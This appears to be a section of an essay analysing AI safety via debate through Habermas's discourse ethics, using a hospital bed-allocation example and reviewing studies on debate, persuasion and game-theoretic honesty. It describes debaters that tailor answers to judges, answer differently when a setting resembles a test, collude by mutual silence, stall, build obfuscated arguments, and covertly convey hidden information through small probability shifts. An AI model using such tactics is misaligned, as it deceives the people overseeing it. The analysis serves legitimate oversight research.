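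It matters little whether a debater believes its conclusion, as long as the judge knows who assigned it. But it is very important that the debater be sincere about evidence, especially when it reports what absent people need or fear. Habermas would probably still object, because participants who argue for assigned conclusions are not trying to convince one another. That is acceptable for a hospital that uses the debate only to collect and test reasons.

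### Letting debaters choose

Debaters could instead choose their own side, as in Irving and colleagues' original design, but the experiment with the described judges shows how easily this goes wrong. A model that knows who will judge it and is told to win chooses the side it expects to win with, so the hospital learns more from its choice about the judge than about the bed rule. The hospital should ask the question before it mentions a judge, a contest or a reward. Kenton and colleagues came close to this in their 2024 open debates, where the debater saw only the question when it chose.

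If the debaters choose their sides honestly, both may choose the same one. The hospital must then either cancel the debate and lose the objections an opponent would have found, or assign one debater the other side and bring back the insincerity. Using models from different companies may not help much, because in the 2025 experiment all four models consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

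A better solution is to change what the second debater has to assert. It could act as a declared critic, looking for the strongest objections to the rule without claiming that the rule is wrong. A critic can sincerely say "The defender has not explained what happens to patients whose normal reading is 88%" even if it expects a good explanation. The critic should also be free to say that an objection has been met, and the defender should be free to give up a point it can no longer support. Carro and colleagues' experiment banned concessions, which kept the debates going but required a debater that had changed its mind to hide it.

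### Detecting insincerity

A reviewer can first ask each debater's model the question outside the debate, in several wordings and without a judge. Five repetitions are too few, because a model that gives the opposite answer one time in five will still give the same answer all five times about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With twenty repetitions, that falls to about 1%. If the model's consistent answer differs from the side it defended, its conclusion was insincere, and the judge should have known that.

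The reviewer should then repeat the question with different descriptions of the judge: a nurse, a hospital accountant, the daughter of a ventilator user. A model that supports the bed rule when the judge is the accountant and opposes it when the judge is the daughter is fitting its answer to what each is likely to approve of. Some of these conversations should look like ordinary use, in case the model answers differently when the setting resembles a test.

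The most useful evidence comes from making the same model argue both sides and comparing its statements of fact. Its conclusions should differ, but if it calls the oximeters' error negligible when defending the rule and dangerous when attacking it, at least one of those statements was insincere. This comparison doesn't require a theory of machine belief, and it identifies the statements that could have misled the judge.

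Passing these tests does not prove sincerity. A person who always tells everyone the same lie would pass, and training might produce a model that repeats one convenient falsehood in every setting. A failure is more informative. The reviewer should then strike out the contradictory statements, along with any reports about patients that nobody can trace to a source, and give the rest of the transcript to a new judge. If the verdict changes, the first judge was relying on statements the debater would not have made to everyone.

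## Persuasion, bias and the absence of coercion

A debater can argue sincerely about the bed rule and still win only because it writes well. Habermas requires that the better reasons alone decide whether people accept a claim. This rules out threats and subtler influence that a judge may not notice.

### What Habermas excludes

The third rule of discourse forbids internal or external coercion that keeps speakers from using their rights. Threats and sanctions are external. If the hospital appoints one of its own nurses as judge while her contract is up for renewal, and her manager wrote the bed rule, her verdict is suspect even if nobody threatens her. A reward can have the same effect as a threat, and an introduction to Habermas from Tufts University lists both paying and threatening people as ways of using them as instruments.

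Internal coercion works through the speaker's own mind. For example, a patient who depends on the ward's doctors may be unable to bring herself to criticise their rule, even though she has the right to speak and they sincerely ask her to.

Habermas also excludes covert influence, in which a speaker hides an aim that the hearer would reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who seek understanding can always state their aims openly, whereas a manipulator usually can't. Suppose a manager tells the judge about a child whom the bed rule saved so that she will stop asking about survival rates. If he told her that was his purpose, the story would no longer work.

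In an AI debate, the judge knows that both debaters are trying to win, but their methods can be hidden from her. She may not realise that a debater wrote "clearly" because the word makes readers feel sure, or praised her careful question because praise makes her easier to persuade.

### Convincing someone and causing a belief

Habermas allows only one kind of influence, which he calls the "unforced force of the better argument". A proof, for example, has a kind of force because a person who follows it can't choose to disbelieve it. That force is unforced because it works only through her own understanding, and she remains free to look for a mistake.

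Suppose two judges turn against the bed rule. Anna has read that oximeters give high readings on dark skin, and she objects because she has worked out who would wait longer as a result. Ben turns against it because he is tired and the attacking debater sounded more confident. Both beliefs have causes, but the attacker convinced only Anna, because only her belief depends on the reasons. She would reconsider if the oximeter figures turned out to be wrong. Ben would have supported the rule if its defender had sounded more confident.

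A photograph of a ventilator user with her grandchildren may help a judge grasp, for the first time, what the woman would lose. The judge's emotional response alone seems a poor reason to call the photograph manipulative. It matters more whether the photograph makes the judge aware of a reason or takes the place of one. If the debater chose this woman because most ventilator users live nothing like her, the photograph misleads.

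### Whether training coerces the debater

Coercion normally means overriding what someone already wants by threatening something worse. Developers may train a debater by rewarding whatever persuades the judge, but this training helps to form the model's tendencies in the first place. One could still call it coercion by sanction, since a debater that loses gets less reward. However, the finished model may have no further reward to gain or lose by the time the hospital uses it.

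The word "coercion" fits better when a developer starts with a model that already has settled habits, such as admitting its mistakes, and training on verdicts suppresses them. Whether this wrongs the model depends on whether it has interests that training can override, a question about AI minds that cannot be settled by Habermas's rules. The rules can still help in assessing how the training affects the discussion. If a debater has been trained never to grant a good objection, the judge misses concessions she needed to hear, whether or not anyone has been coerced.

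The hospital pays its nurses, but that doesn't make their opinions of the bed rule worthless. A bonus for supporting the rule would make their support less credible. Habermas thought that people in areas of life run by money and administrative power tend to drift into strategic action. Hans Joas objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every sphere of action contains many different types of action. Joas seems right about the nurses. But a debater's reward in training is like the bonus, because it depends on persuading the judge.

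What Habermas called systematically distorted communication is a human parallel. The rhetoric scholar Alan Gross, quoting a 1982 essay, explains that speakers in such communication deceive themselves, whereas manipulators deceive other people. A surgeon may sincerely think he is looking for the fairest rule while he steers every discussion towards the one that suits his department. A trained AI debater might likewise describe itself as seeking the truth, although training has shaped its style to win. The judge faces the same difficulty even if the debater has no self to deceive.

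"Coercion" is therefore probably the wrong word for what training does to a debater, but a reviewer should still look for damage caused by the training. The developer can test the version of the model from before debate training on the same questions. If that version's answers include the concession that the bed rule is hard on ventilator users, and the trained version's answers never do, the hospital should show the judge the earlier answers.

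### Judges who have already made up their minds

The judge is free to choose either side, but this does not guarantee that the better argument will persuade her. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested 68 judges, chosen from 650 candidates, who had strong views about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific mainstream and half were sceptical of it.

The judges assessed specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. A person who rightly believes that masks work might reject this true claim because it sounds like an attack on masks. The researchers used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In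 consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' general view | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The paper's abstract reports 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but this is the gap between debate and consultancy after the sessions, and about half of it arose because consultancy made these judges worse. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

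The opposing debater seems to have protected mainstream judges against bad arguments. These judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where a consultant argued alone. When a consultant contradicted them, judges changed their minds 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong.

These results are encouraging for debate, though judges still got three claims in ten wrong after it and tended to be overconfident. Most judged several debates, so they may have improved with practice. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which were right 78.5% of the time with profiles imitating particular people and 69.8% without profiles. Only AI judges assessed claims about climate change, so the evidence about people comes from one topic.

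### Persuasion by volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI systems can change people's views, whether or not the systems' claims are true. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a topic unrelated to politics.

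The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI raised it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

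The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Coaching the debaters for another eight hours narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12.

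Across the 13 groups the researchers compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information. The share of its claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt it had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little support. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Under the first two explanations, the AI could be convincing people in Habermas's sense, provided its claims are true. Under the third, it merely causes belief, because listeners respond to the number of arguments without weighing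 them.

The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers note that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. This is some evidence that the AI did more than overwhelm people. Still, the fading of both effects is a reason for the hospital not to rely on what a judge thinks ten minutes after reading a debate.

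The experiments show how much influence an opponent may have to counteract, but they do not show that AI debate fails, because no opponent took part in these conversations. They also suggest limiting the number of factual claims as well as words, since a debater can fit many claims into a hundred words.

### Arguments too tangled to check

A judge can also go wrong when nobody uses rhetoric. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. But real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

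Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. Whenever he picks a range, she divides it again. He will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, so the judge will decide for Alice.

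Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments emerged without prompting in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. As a remedy, the paper gives the debaters different jobs.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
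3. Alice picks one of these claims and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something the judge can decide.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose exactly one of her ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks will probably be true, in which case his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and she gets it only if she correctly predicts the error's direction, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't locate herself. An honest Alice, who knows which claims are true, can find Bob's large errors and be rewarded for them.

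Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computing effort comparable to Alice's. The result holds on average over many questions, and they do not test it experimentally in their paper. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

The method has a price, because Bob can defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every step. Alice can be sure of winning only with arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. The paper measures this with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong:

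P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken for her claim to be false, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being mistaken, her claim has at most a 4% chance of being false. A proof with a hundred steps, all of them essential, is much less stable. Its ρ is 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being mistaken, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100%.

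Unfortunately, Habermas's universalization principle (U) makes moral arguments look more like the proof. If the defender of the bed rule divides the people affected into a hundred groups and claims that each group could accept the rule, one false claim defeats it. Prover-estimator debate would then have little advantage over checking every group. The judge must also be right about the small claim at the end, which is difficult if that claim is about what ventilator users could accept.

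### When there is no answer key

Rahman and colleagues could tell helpful changes of mind from harmful ones because experts had already checked the claims. Without those checks, they would have known only that judges changed their answer in about 60% of the consultancies where the consultant contradicted them, not that 62 of these changes were corrections and 71 were mistakes.

Suppose 40 out of 100 judges support a hospital's bed rule before a debate and 60 support it afterwards. The AI defending the rule may have given twenty people a good reason, or it may have worn them down. Neither their confidence nor their feeling that the debate was fair shows which happened, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could feel well informed after hearing false claims.

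In a debate about hospital beds, a patient's fear of suffocating is part of what the rule does to people, so the hospital can't simply remove everything emotional and see whether the verdict changes. Deleting that fear would bias the debate towards whichever burdens are easiest to put in numbers.

Still, moral debates contain many factual claims that someone other than the judge can check, such as how far oximeters misread dark skin or how many patients die while waiting. Checking these claims won't establish that the rule is right, but it removes one way of winning without good reasons. The checker should finish before the judge decides, because a later correction may not undo the impression a false figure has made.

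### An equally persuasive opponent

A supporter of AI debate can reply that these dangers come from having a single persuader. If both sides are equally fluent, confident and charming, these qualities should cancel out, and judges should decide based on the reasons. Rahman and colleagues' findings support this reply for mainstream judges, who gave up correct answers much less often when they heard both sides.

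The reply assumes that both sides use the same methods and that these work equally well for each. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric aimed at human biases can move judges towards the side using it, whether or not that side is right, even in a debate with an opponent. An honest debater that refuses to use such rhetoric may therefore need better arguments to be equally persuasive.

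Equally skilled debaters may not be equally persuasive either. Carro and colleagues found that judges' prior beliefs can make one side's task easier. A false claim may also take less space than its correction. A debater can write "the hospital consulted every patient group" in six words, while its opponent needs fifty to explain who was left out. A limit of a hundred words for each side then favours the debater that makes false claims.

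Even when presentation helps both sides equally on average, its effects in a single debate can outweigh the difference between their reasons. Suppose the better side's reasons are worth one point more to the judge, and each side's presentation adds or subtracts an independent, normally distributed amount that averages zero. If the standard deviation of each amount is one point, the better side wins about 76% of debates. If both debaters become so skilled that it rises to three points, the better side wins only about 59%. The verdict is then a much weaker indication of which side had the better reasons, even though neither debater has gained an advantage over the other.

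An opponent also has no reason to expose flattery that both debaters use, even if it makes the judge too sure of herself to ask a lung specialist for help. In a tangled argument, an equally capable opponent may be just as unable to find the flaw.

The reply is therefore strongest when the opponent can identify the trick, explain it briefly and gain by exposing it, as with a misquoted survival rate. When the influence lies in the tone of the whole debate, the reply is at its weakest, because no single sentence is false and the opponent has nothing to refute.

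### Finding out what moved the judge

To test whether style decided the debate, the hospital can have someone rewrite both sides in the same plain language, keeping every claim, reason and piece of evidence. Each side's supporters should confirm that nothing is missing, including the patients' own accounts of what they fear. New judges then read either the original or the plain version. If the original wins support for the bed rule and the plain version does not, the wording probably produced much of that support. The test needs many judges, because with only twenty for each version, a difference of three or four votes will often arise by chance.

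The hospital could also run the reverse test by giving new judges a version that is just as fluent but leaves out the defender's best evidence. If the rule wins as easily as before, the evidence probably wasn't what persuaded the original judges. The hospital should tell the new judges afterwards what it left out, because hiding this from them would itself be covert influence, which the test is meant to detect.

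Judges should also write down the reasons that persuaded them, without looking back at the transcript. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification with each final answer. A judge who can only write that one side "made more good points" has given the hospital no reason it could offer a patient. But people can invent respectable reasons after they have decided. The hospital can test for this by asking the judge which fact, if false, would change her mind, and then having someone check it. If it is false and she keeps her verdict without giving another reason, she was probably relying on something else.

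Finally, the hospital can tell the judge how the debaters tried to persuade her. It might point out that one of them praised her four times, or gave no source for nine of its fifteen claims. She should then have a few weeks before she decides again. A judge who still supports the bed rule, and can explain why to a ventilator user who asks, has probably been convinced. If she no longer supports the rule and can't remember why she did, the hospital should not tell its patients that the better argument won.

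## Whether a zero-sum contest can serve agreement

Good reasons may convince the judge of an AI debate, but the debaters gain nothing by being convinced themselves. When doctors and patients discuss the bed rule, a surgeon who says "You're right, I hadn't thought of that" brings everyone closer to agreement, whereas a debater that wrote the same thing would lose the debate.

In Habermas's terms, a debater trained in a zero-sum contest acts strategically. It makes statements to win the judge's decision and treats a good reason from its opponent as an obstacle. Participants in a discourse may also start from opposed views, but each must be able to agree with the other.

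### The price of conceding

Suppose the winner of a debate gets +1 and the loser −1. The hospital has assigned one debater to attack the bed rule, and halfway through, the attacker's own assessment is that the rule is right. The judge makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. If the attacker concedes, it gets −1. If it argues on, it wins whenever the judge errs, so its expected payoff is

0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

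The attacker therefore does better by continuing to argue than by conceding, even if the judge errs only once in a thousand debates. If conceding always loses in training, models will learn not to do it, even if they never calculate these odds.

The attacker can also gain by making the judge less reliable. If it confuses her enough that she errs 45% of the time, its expected payoff rises to −0.1. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expect something like this from AI debaters, because people who are losing at Go sometimes complicate the game to make the result depend more on luck.

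The developer could reduce the penalty for conceding and still keep the reward zero-sum, for example by scoring a concession as −0.3 for the debater that concedes and +0.3 for its opponent. The attacker would now concede, since −0.3 is better than −0.4. But so would any debater with less than a 35% chance of winning, including one that is right about the rule but faces a prejudiced judge. The hospital would learn from the concession what the debater expects the judge to decide, which may have little to do with whether the rule is right.

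### Rewarding both debaters for a correct verdict

The developer could instead give both debaters +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table compares the two schemes for an attacker that is certain, correctly, that the rule is right.

| Reward | Attacker concedes | Attacker argues on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | −1 | −0.4 |
| Shared, for a correct verdict | +1 | +0.4 |

With the shared reward, the attacker concedes. A less certain attacker should concede only when it is more than 70% sure that the rule is right, because otherwise the judge is more reliable. We would want a sensible colleague to behave in roughly this way.

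However, the shared reward also makes the attacker less persistent. Suppose the attacker is about to lose, and one more search has a 30% chance of finding an objection that would change the judge's mind. A third of these objections are sound and the rest are misleading. In the zero-sum debate, changing the verdict is worth two points to the attacker, so the search is worth 0.6 points on average. With the shared reward, only sound objections are worth anything, so the search is worth 0.2 points. If the computing time for the search is equivalent to losing 0.3 points, only the zero-sum attacker will search. The hospital then hears a sound objection one time in ten that it would otherwise have missed, but it also hears a misleading one two times in ten.

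A shared reward has a further problem on moral questions, because nobody can reward debaters for a correct verdict without knowing which verdict is correct. The developer would have to reward something else, such as how good both answers seem to the judge. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may then collude on the principle "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". The attacker might keep quiet about the oximeters while the defender ignores the gaps in the attacker's survey of patients. Both would look good, and the judge would learn less than from a hostile exchange. In a zero-sum debate, an omission that helps one side hurts the other, so the other side has a reason to point it out.

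For a disputed norm, a developer has to choose between debaters that never give in and debaters that may go easy on each other. The zero-sum reward seems better for finding objections, but it is a poor model of how people reach agreement.

### Competition in Habermas's own theory

Habermas's idea of discourse includes opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1983 description of argument as a "search for truth" organized like "a competition for better arguments". A supporter of AI debate might read this as allowing a contest, but how much it allows depends on which of his three levels of rules the remark belongs to.

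In *Assessing the Cogency of Arguments*, Rehg (2005) explains the levels as three ways of looking at the same argument: as a product, which has to be logical; as a procedure, in which one side proposes something and the other opposes it; and as a process of communication, to which the rules against exclusion and coercion apply.

The competition belongs to the level of procedure, where Habermas also speaks of a "cooperative division of labor between proponents and opponents". This allows much of what AI debate involves, since people may take opposite sides and one may spend the whole discussion looking for faults in the other's case. But at the level of process, Habermas excludes every motive except a cooperative search for the truth. Rehg infers that participants must not compete out of self-interest and should aim only to produce the better argument.

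AI debate assigns one debater to argue for a claim and another to argue against it, but gives them no motive to reach agreement. Two doctors who agree to argue for and against the bed rule can drop these roles once one of them has heard enough, whereas a debater with a zero-sum reward has to keep its role until the judge decides.

Habermas's rule that speakers may assert only what they believe also belongs to the level of procedure. Rehg thinks this rule is too strict for inquiries in which people only want to try out a hypothesis. If he is right, assigning sides departs less from discourse than rewarding victory does, since people who try out a hypothesis are free to abandon it.

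Even if nobody's motives are as pure as Habermas requires, Rehg reads him as saying that participants must take an accusation of ulterior motives seriously. If a surgeon's colleagues say he is only defending his department's beds, for example, he must deny it or explain himself. But if someone complains that an AI debater argues only to win, the developer can agree, because the debate is designed as a zero-sum contest.

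Rehg finds a further, institutional level in Habermas's later work on law and democracy. Parliaments have to pass laws by some date, so they need rules that end a discussion before everyone is satisfied. A hospital using AI debate to allocate beds tonight could defend a judge and a time limit in the same way. The zero-sum reward would be harder to defend this way, because a debate can finish on time without one.

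### Opponents who serve an audience

Other theorists defend adversarial argument for its effect on listeners. The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 2005 that democracies should promote debate rather than discussion. Even people from different backgrounds may discuss a question without hearing the case against what most of them already think, because nobody has the job of presenting it. Manin therefore wanted organisers to invite speakers for opposing positions.

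Manin's argument is a good one for giving the bed rule an official opponent. A committee of intensive care doctors might talk for hours without mentioning lung patients whose readings are always low. But Manin also wanted to keep such debates separate from election campaigns, in which speakers gain office by beating each other. His argument supports having opposed speakers much more than rewarding them for victory.

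In *Deliberative Rhetoric*, Kock draws on his studies of political debates in Denmark and the European Union, in which politicians try to win over their audience, often without giving reasons or answering objections they know about. Kock would prefer the audience to use the politicians, by treating a debate as a chance to learn each side's position in detail and the reasons for it. A hospital that followed his advice would care less about who won and more about whether its patients understood the arguments better afterwards.

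The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) hold that disagreement helps because human reasoning developed for arguing with other people. When people look for reasons, they mostly find ones that support what they already believe, but they are better at judging the reasons other people give them. A person thinking alone, or a group whose members all agree, is therefore likely to become more confident in a mistake. When people who disagree argue, each side finds the reasons the other missed.

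AI debate produces one-sided arguments and has someone else evaluate them, which Mercier and Landemore's theory seems to support. But in a human group that works well, the same people do both. The surgeon argues for his rule, hears the lung patient's objection and may change his mind. In AI debate the debaters only argue, so only the judge can learn anything from the exchange.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of mathematical proof shows how opponents can cooperate. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a conclusion, and a sceptic, who looks for gaps. They oppose each other at every step, but both want a proof that holds, so both succeed if the sceptic finds a gap and the prover repairs it.

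Her example suggests a way to run the debate about the bed rule. The attacker might point out that doctors will misjudge patients with dark skin, and the defender might reply by adding a blood test to the rule. In a zero-sum debate, the judge must decide whether the repair counts as a win or a loss for the defender, even though the repaired rule is better for everyone affected. The hospital could avoid this by rewarding the attacker for every flaw that independent reviewers confirm, whether or not the defender can repair it. The attacker would then lose nothing by agreeing that a repair works.

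The philosopher Janice Moulton made a more basic complaint in a 1983 essay on what she called the adversary method. She criticised philosophers for assuming that the best way to evaluate a view is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She thought this assumption led them to concentrate on isolated claims that an opponent could attack with a counterexample, and to neglect how the ideas in a whole system fit together. She also objected to treating aggression as a sign of ability.

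AI debaters do not have to be aggressive, but the rest of Moulton's criticism applies to them. The attacker and the defender might exchange thirty statements about oximeters while neither asks why the hospital has so few beds, or whether its rules for admission, transfer and discharge together leave lung patients worse off at every stage. The combination of rules could be unacceptable even if each rule survived its own debate. A hospital can partly correct for this by asking someone on neither side to review the rules together.

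### Whether strategic debaters can cooperate

So far, the case against AI debate has relied on Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics object both to his tendency to treat strategic actors as selfish and to his assumption that they cooperate only as long as it suits them.

James Johnson, Joseph Heath and Uwe Steinhoff, among others, reject both assumptions. For example, two unions planning a joint campaign for safer wards may calculate every move and still keep their promises to each other for years.

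The critics are right, but their point does little to help AI debate. An attacker that cared only about lung patients would have the same reason as a selfish one to exaggerate their suffering and to ignore the ventilator users. Debaters who act strategically can still cooperate in some ways, such as taking turns, staying within the word limit and quoting documents accurately, much as partisan lawyers can serve a fair trial.

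Steinhoff also objects to one of Habermas's definitions of communicative action, which says that speakers aim only to have others understand and accept what they say. Almost everyone who speaks has some further purpose. A nurse who explains the bed rule to a patient's family wants them to accept it, but she may also want to finish her shift. Habermas's better definition allows speakers to have further goals as long as they pursue them by reaching understanding and do so without reservation.

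On this definition, wanting to win does not by itself make a debater strategic. A junior doctor who hopes a good performance will get her promoted can still argue communicatively, as long as she relies only on reasons she is willing to have examined and drops those that fail. The attacker in the payoff example fails this condition because it keeps arguing after its own assessment has changed. The hospital can look for this in a transcript by checking whether a debater ever withdraws a refuted claim or only moves on to another.

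Heath and Steinhoff disagree about whether the distinction holds. Steinhoff argues that communicative rationality reduces to the ordinary rationality of choosing means to ends. Heath argues that such reasoning cannot explain how people use language, which would support Habermas. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this, because even if Steinhoff is right and reaching an understanding is just one more goal, it is a different goal from winning. The two goals call for different behaviour once a debater finds that its opponent has the better case.

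### When honesty is the best strategy

Someone who accepts that debaters are strategic might still trust the contest because its rules can make honesty the winning strategy. Game theorists have worked out conditions under which they do.

Kovařík and Carey study a simple game in which a long list of facts describes the world. Two debaters who know all the facts each answer a question, then take turns revealing one fact at a time. The judge updates her opinion by the rules of probability, except that she doesn't account for the debaters choosing facts that suit them. A debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to her final opinion than its opponent's is. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

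If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the best strategy is to answer truthfully. Either debater can reveal all of those facts alone, so neither can gain by relying on the judge to be mistaken. But if the answer depends on even one more fact than that, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

This limit is a problem for Habermas's universalization principle (U). Suppose a norm is valid only if ten groups could all accept it, and in fact they could. The judge starts out thinking that each group has an independent 50% chance of accepting. The defender uses its six turns to show that six groups accept, while the attacker reveals irrelevant facts. The judge is still unsure about the other four groups, so she gives the norm a 0.5⁴ (about 6%) probability of being valid. She will probably reject a valid norm, even though the defender told the truth as well as it could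 and she calculated correctly.

Kovařík and Carey think debate will work better when debaters can make broad claims and have to stand by them. The defender could then claim that all ten groups accept and leave the attacker to name one that doesn't. This is a big improvement, provided the judge can check the group the attacker names.

On other questions, the judge keeps changing her mind until the end, so whoever speaks last wins. She may favour the bed rule because it helps the sickest, turn against it because oximeters misread dark skin, return to it because a blood test corrects the error, and then doubt it again because the test takes time. Kovařík and Carey show that the size of this effect puts a lower bound on how wrong the result could be. If the judge ends up 80% sure of the rule when the defender speaks last and 40% sure when the attacker does, then at least one of the answers that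 a debater could rationally give is wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

A debater can also win by stalling. It raises an unlikely problem, its opponent spends a turn explaining why there is no problem, and the debater raises another. If the judge loses patience before this ends, she goes with her first impression.

Debate works much better in this model when each fact is independent evidence for or against an answer. A fact that doubles the odds and another that halves them cancel out in any order. Each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence first, so the judge can stop once the remaining evidence is too weak to change the result. The final error depends only on how much more unpresented evidence one side has than the other.

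Buying a car may be roughly like this, but a dispute about a norm usually isn't. For example, lung patients' low readings on an ordinary day count heavily against a rule based on raw readings, but hardly at all against one that compares each patient with her usual level. Adding up the evidence is also a problem in itself, because under (U) one group's well-founded refusal is enough to defeat a norm, however many small advantages it has for everyone else. A judge who weighs the pros against the cons is therefore closer to the utilitarians than to Habermas.

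In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) considers debates with more than two debaters. All of them know which of two answers is true, and each wants the judge to choose the answer it has given. They announce their answers in turn. If everyone agrees, the judge has to accept that answer. Otherwise each debater presents evidence for its own answer, and it can always find some. Those who backed the winning answer have equal chances of getting the reward. The judge again ignores that the debaters selected the evidence. After enough rounds, the answer backed by more debaters wins, and a tie goes to the answer that is easier to support.

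Suppose two debaters compete for a reward, and the true answer is slightly easier to support than a false one. If the first debater lies, the second can win the whole reward by telling the truth. The first debater therefore tells the truth. The second does too, because contradicting a true answer would lose.

With three debaters there can be no tie. If the first two disagree, the third can join either of them and share the reward, so even a slight preference decides which one it joins. If all three slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, the third would side with a liar. The other two can foresee this, so all three lie. By the same reasoning, all three would tell the truth if they slightly preferred the judge to be right.

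In Sornwanee's model, honesty depends on which answer is easier to support when the number of debaters is even, and on what the debaters want when it is odd. AI debate normally has two debaters, so the ease of supporting an answer matters more. This is worrying for the bed rule because the hospital has years of oxygen readings but very few records of what patients think about waiting. If evidence against the rule is harder to find, two debaters that know the rule is wrong may still both endorse it, and the judge would then see no disagreement.

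*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* restates a stronger guarantee, first proved in 2024, for the strict form of cross-examination. If a claim is true, the debater defending it has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does. The guarantee holds for questions that a long series of written steps would answer. Some steps may require human judgment, provided the judge can ask for it repeatedly and get independent answers. Small errors in individual steps must also not change the result too much.

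A hospital could write such a series of steps for the bed rule, for example by specifying whom to consult about each burden and how to combine their answers. The guarantee would then apply to what these steps lead to. If the steps call for consulting only doctors, an honest debater can reliably win by reporting what the doctors would conclude, and the lung patients will still be left out. People would then have to dispute the choice of steps instead of the norm, and the guarantee does not cover that choice.

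*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can pursue a hidden aim through its choice of true claims, their wording and their order, with little effect on its chance of winning. In the paper's mathematical example, the debater slightly shifts its probability estimates in each round to convey information about something unrelated to the question. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the information adds up over many rounds. In a debate about beds, a debater might defend a good rule using only accurate examples, most of which happen to show lung patients missing their appointments. The judge would reach the right verdict but think less of lung patients afterwards. The paper proposes checking for consistent leanings across several rounds, which leaves less room for this strategy.

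All these results assume that the question has an answer before the debate starts. Kovařík and Carey's debaters also know every fact that bears on the answer. But ventilator users might change their minds about the bed rule after talking to other patients. Their new views would bear on whether the rule is valid, and no debater can reveal those views before they exist.

### Tested reasons and shared acceptance

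A contest is good at testing reasons. If a capable opponent with every incentive to prove the hospital's survival figures wrong has tried and failed, the figures deserve more trust than if nobody had tried. The same is true of the claim that a blood test would correct the oximeters. The opponent's motives matter little here, because a reader can check the objections without knowing why anyone raised them.

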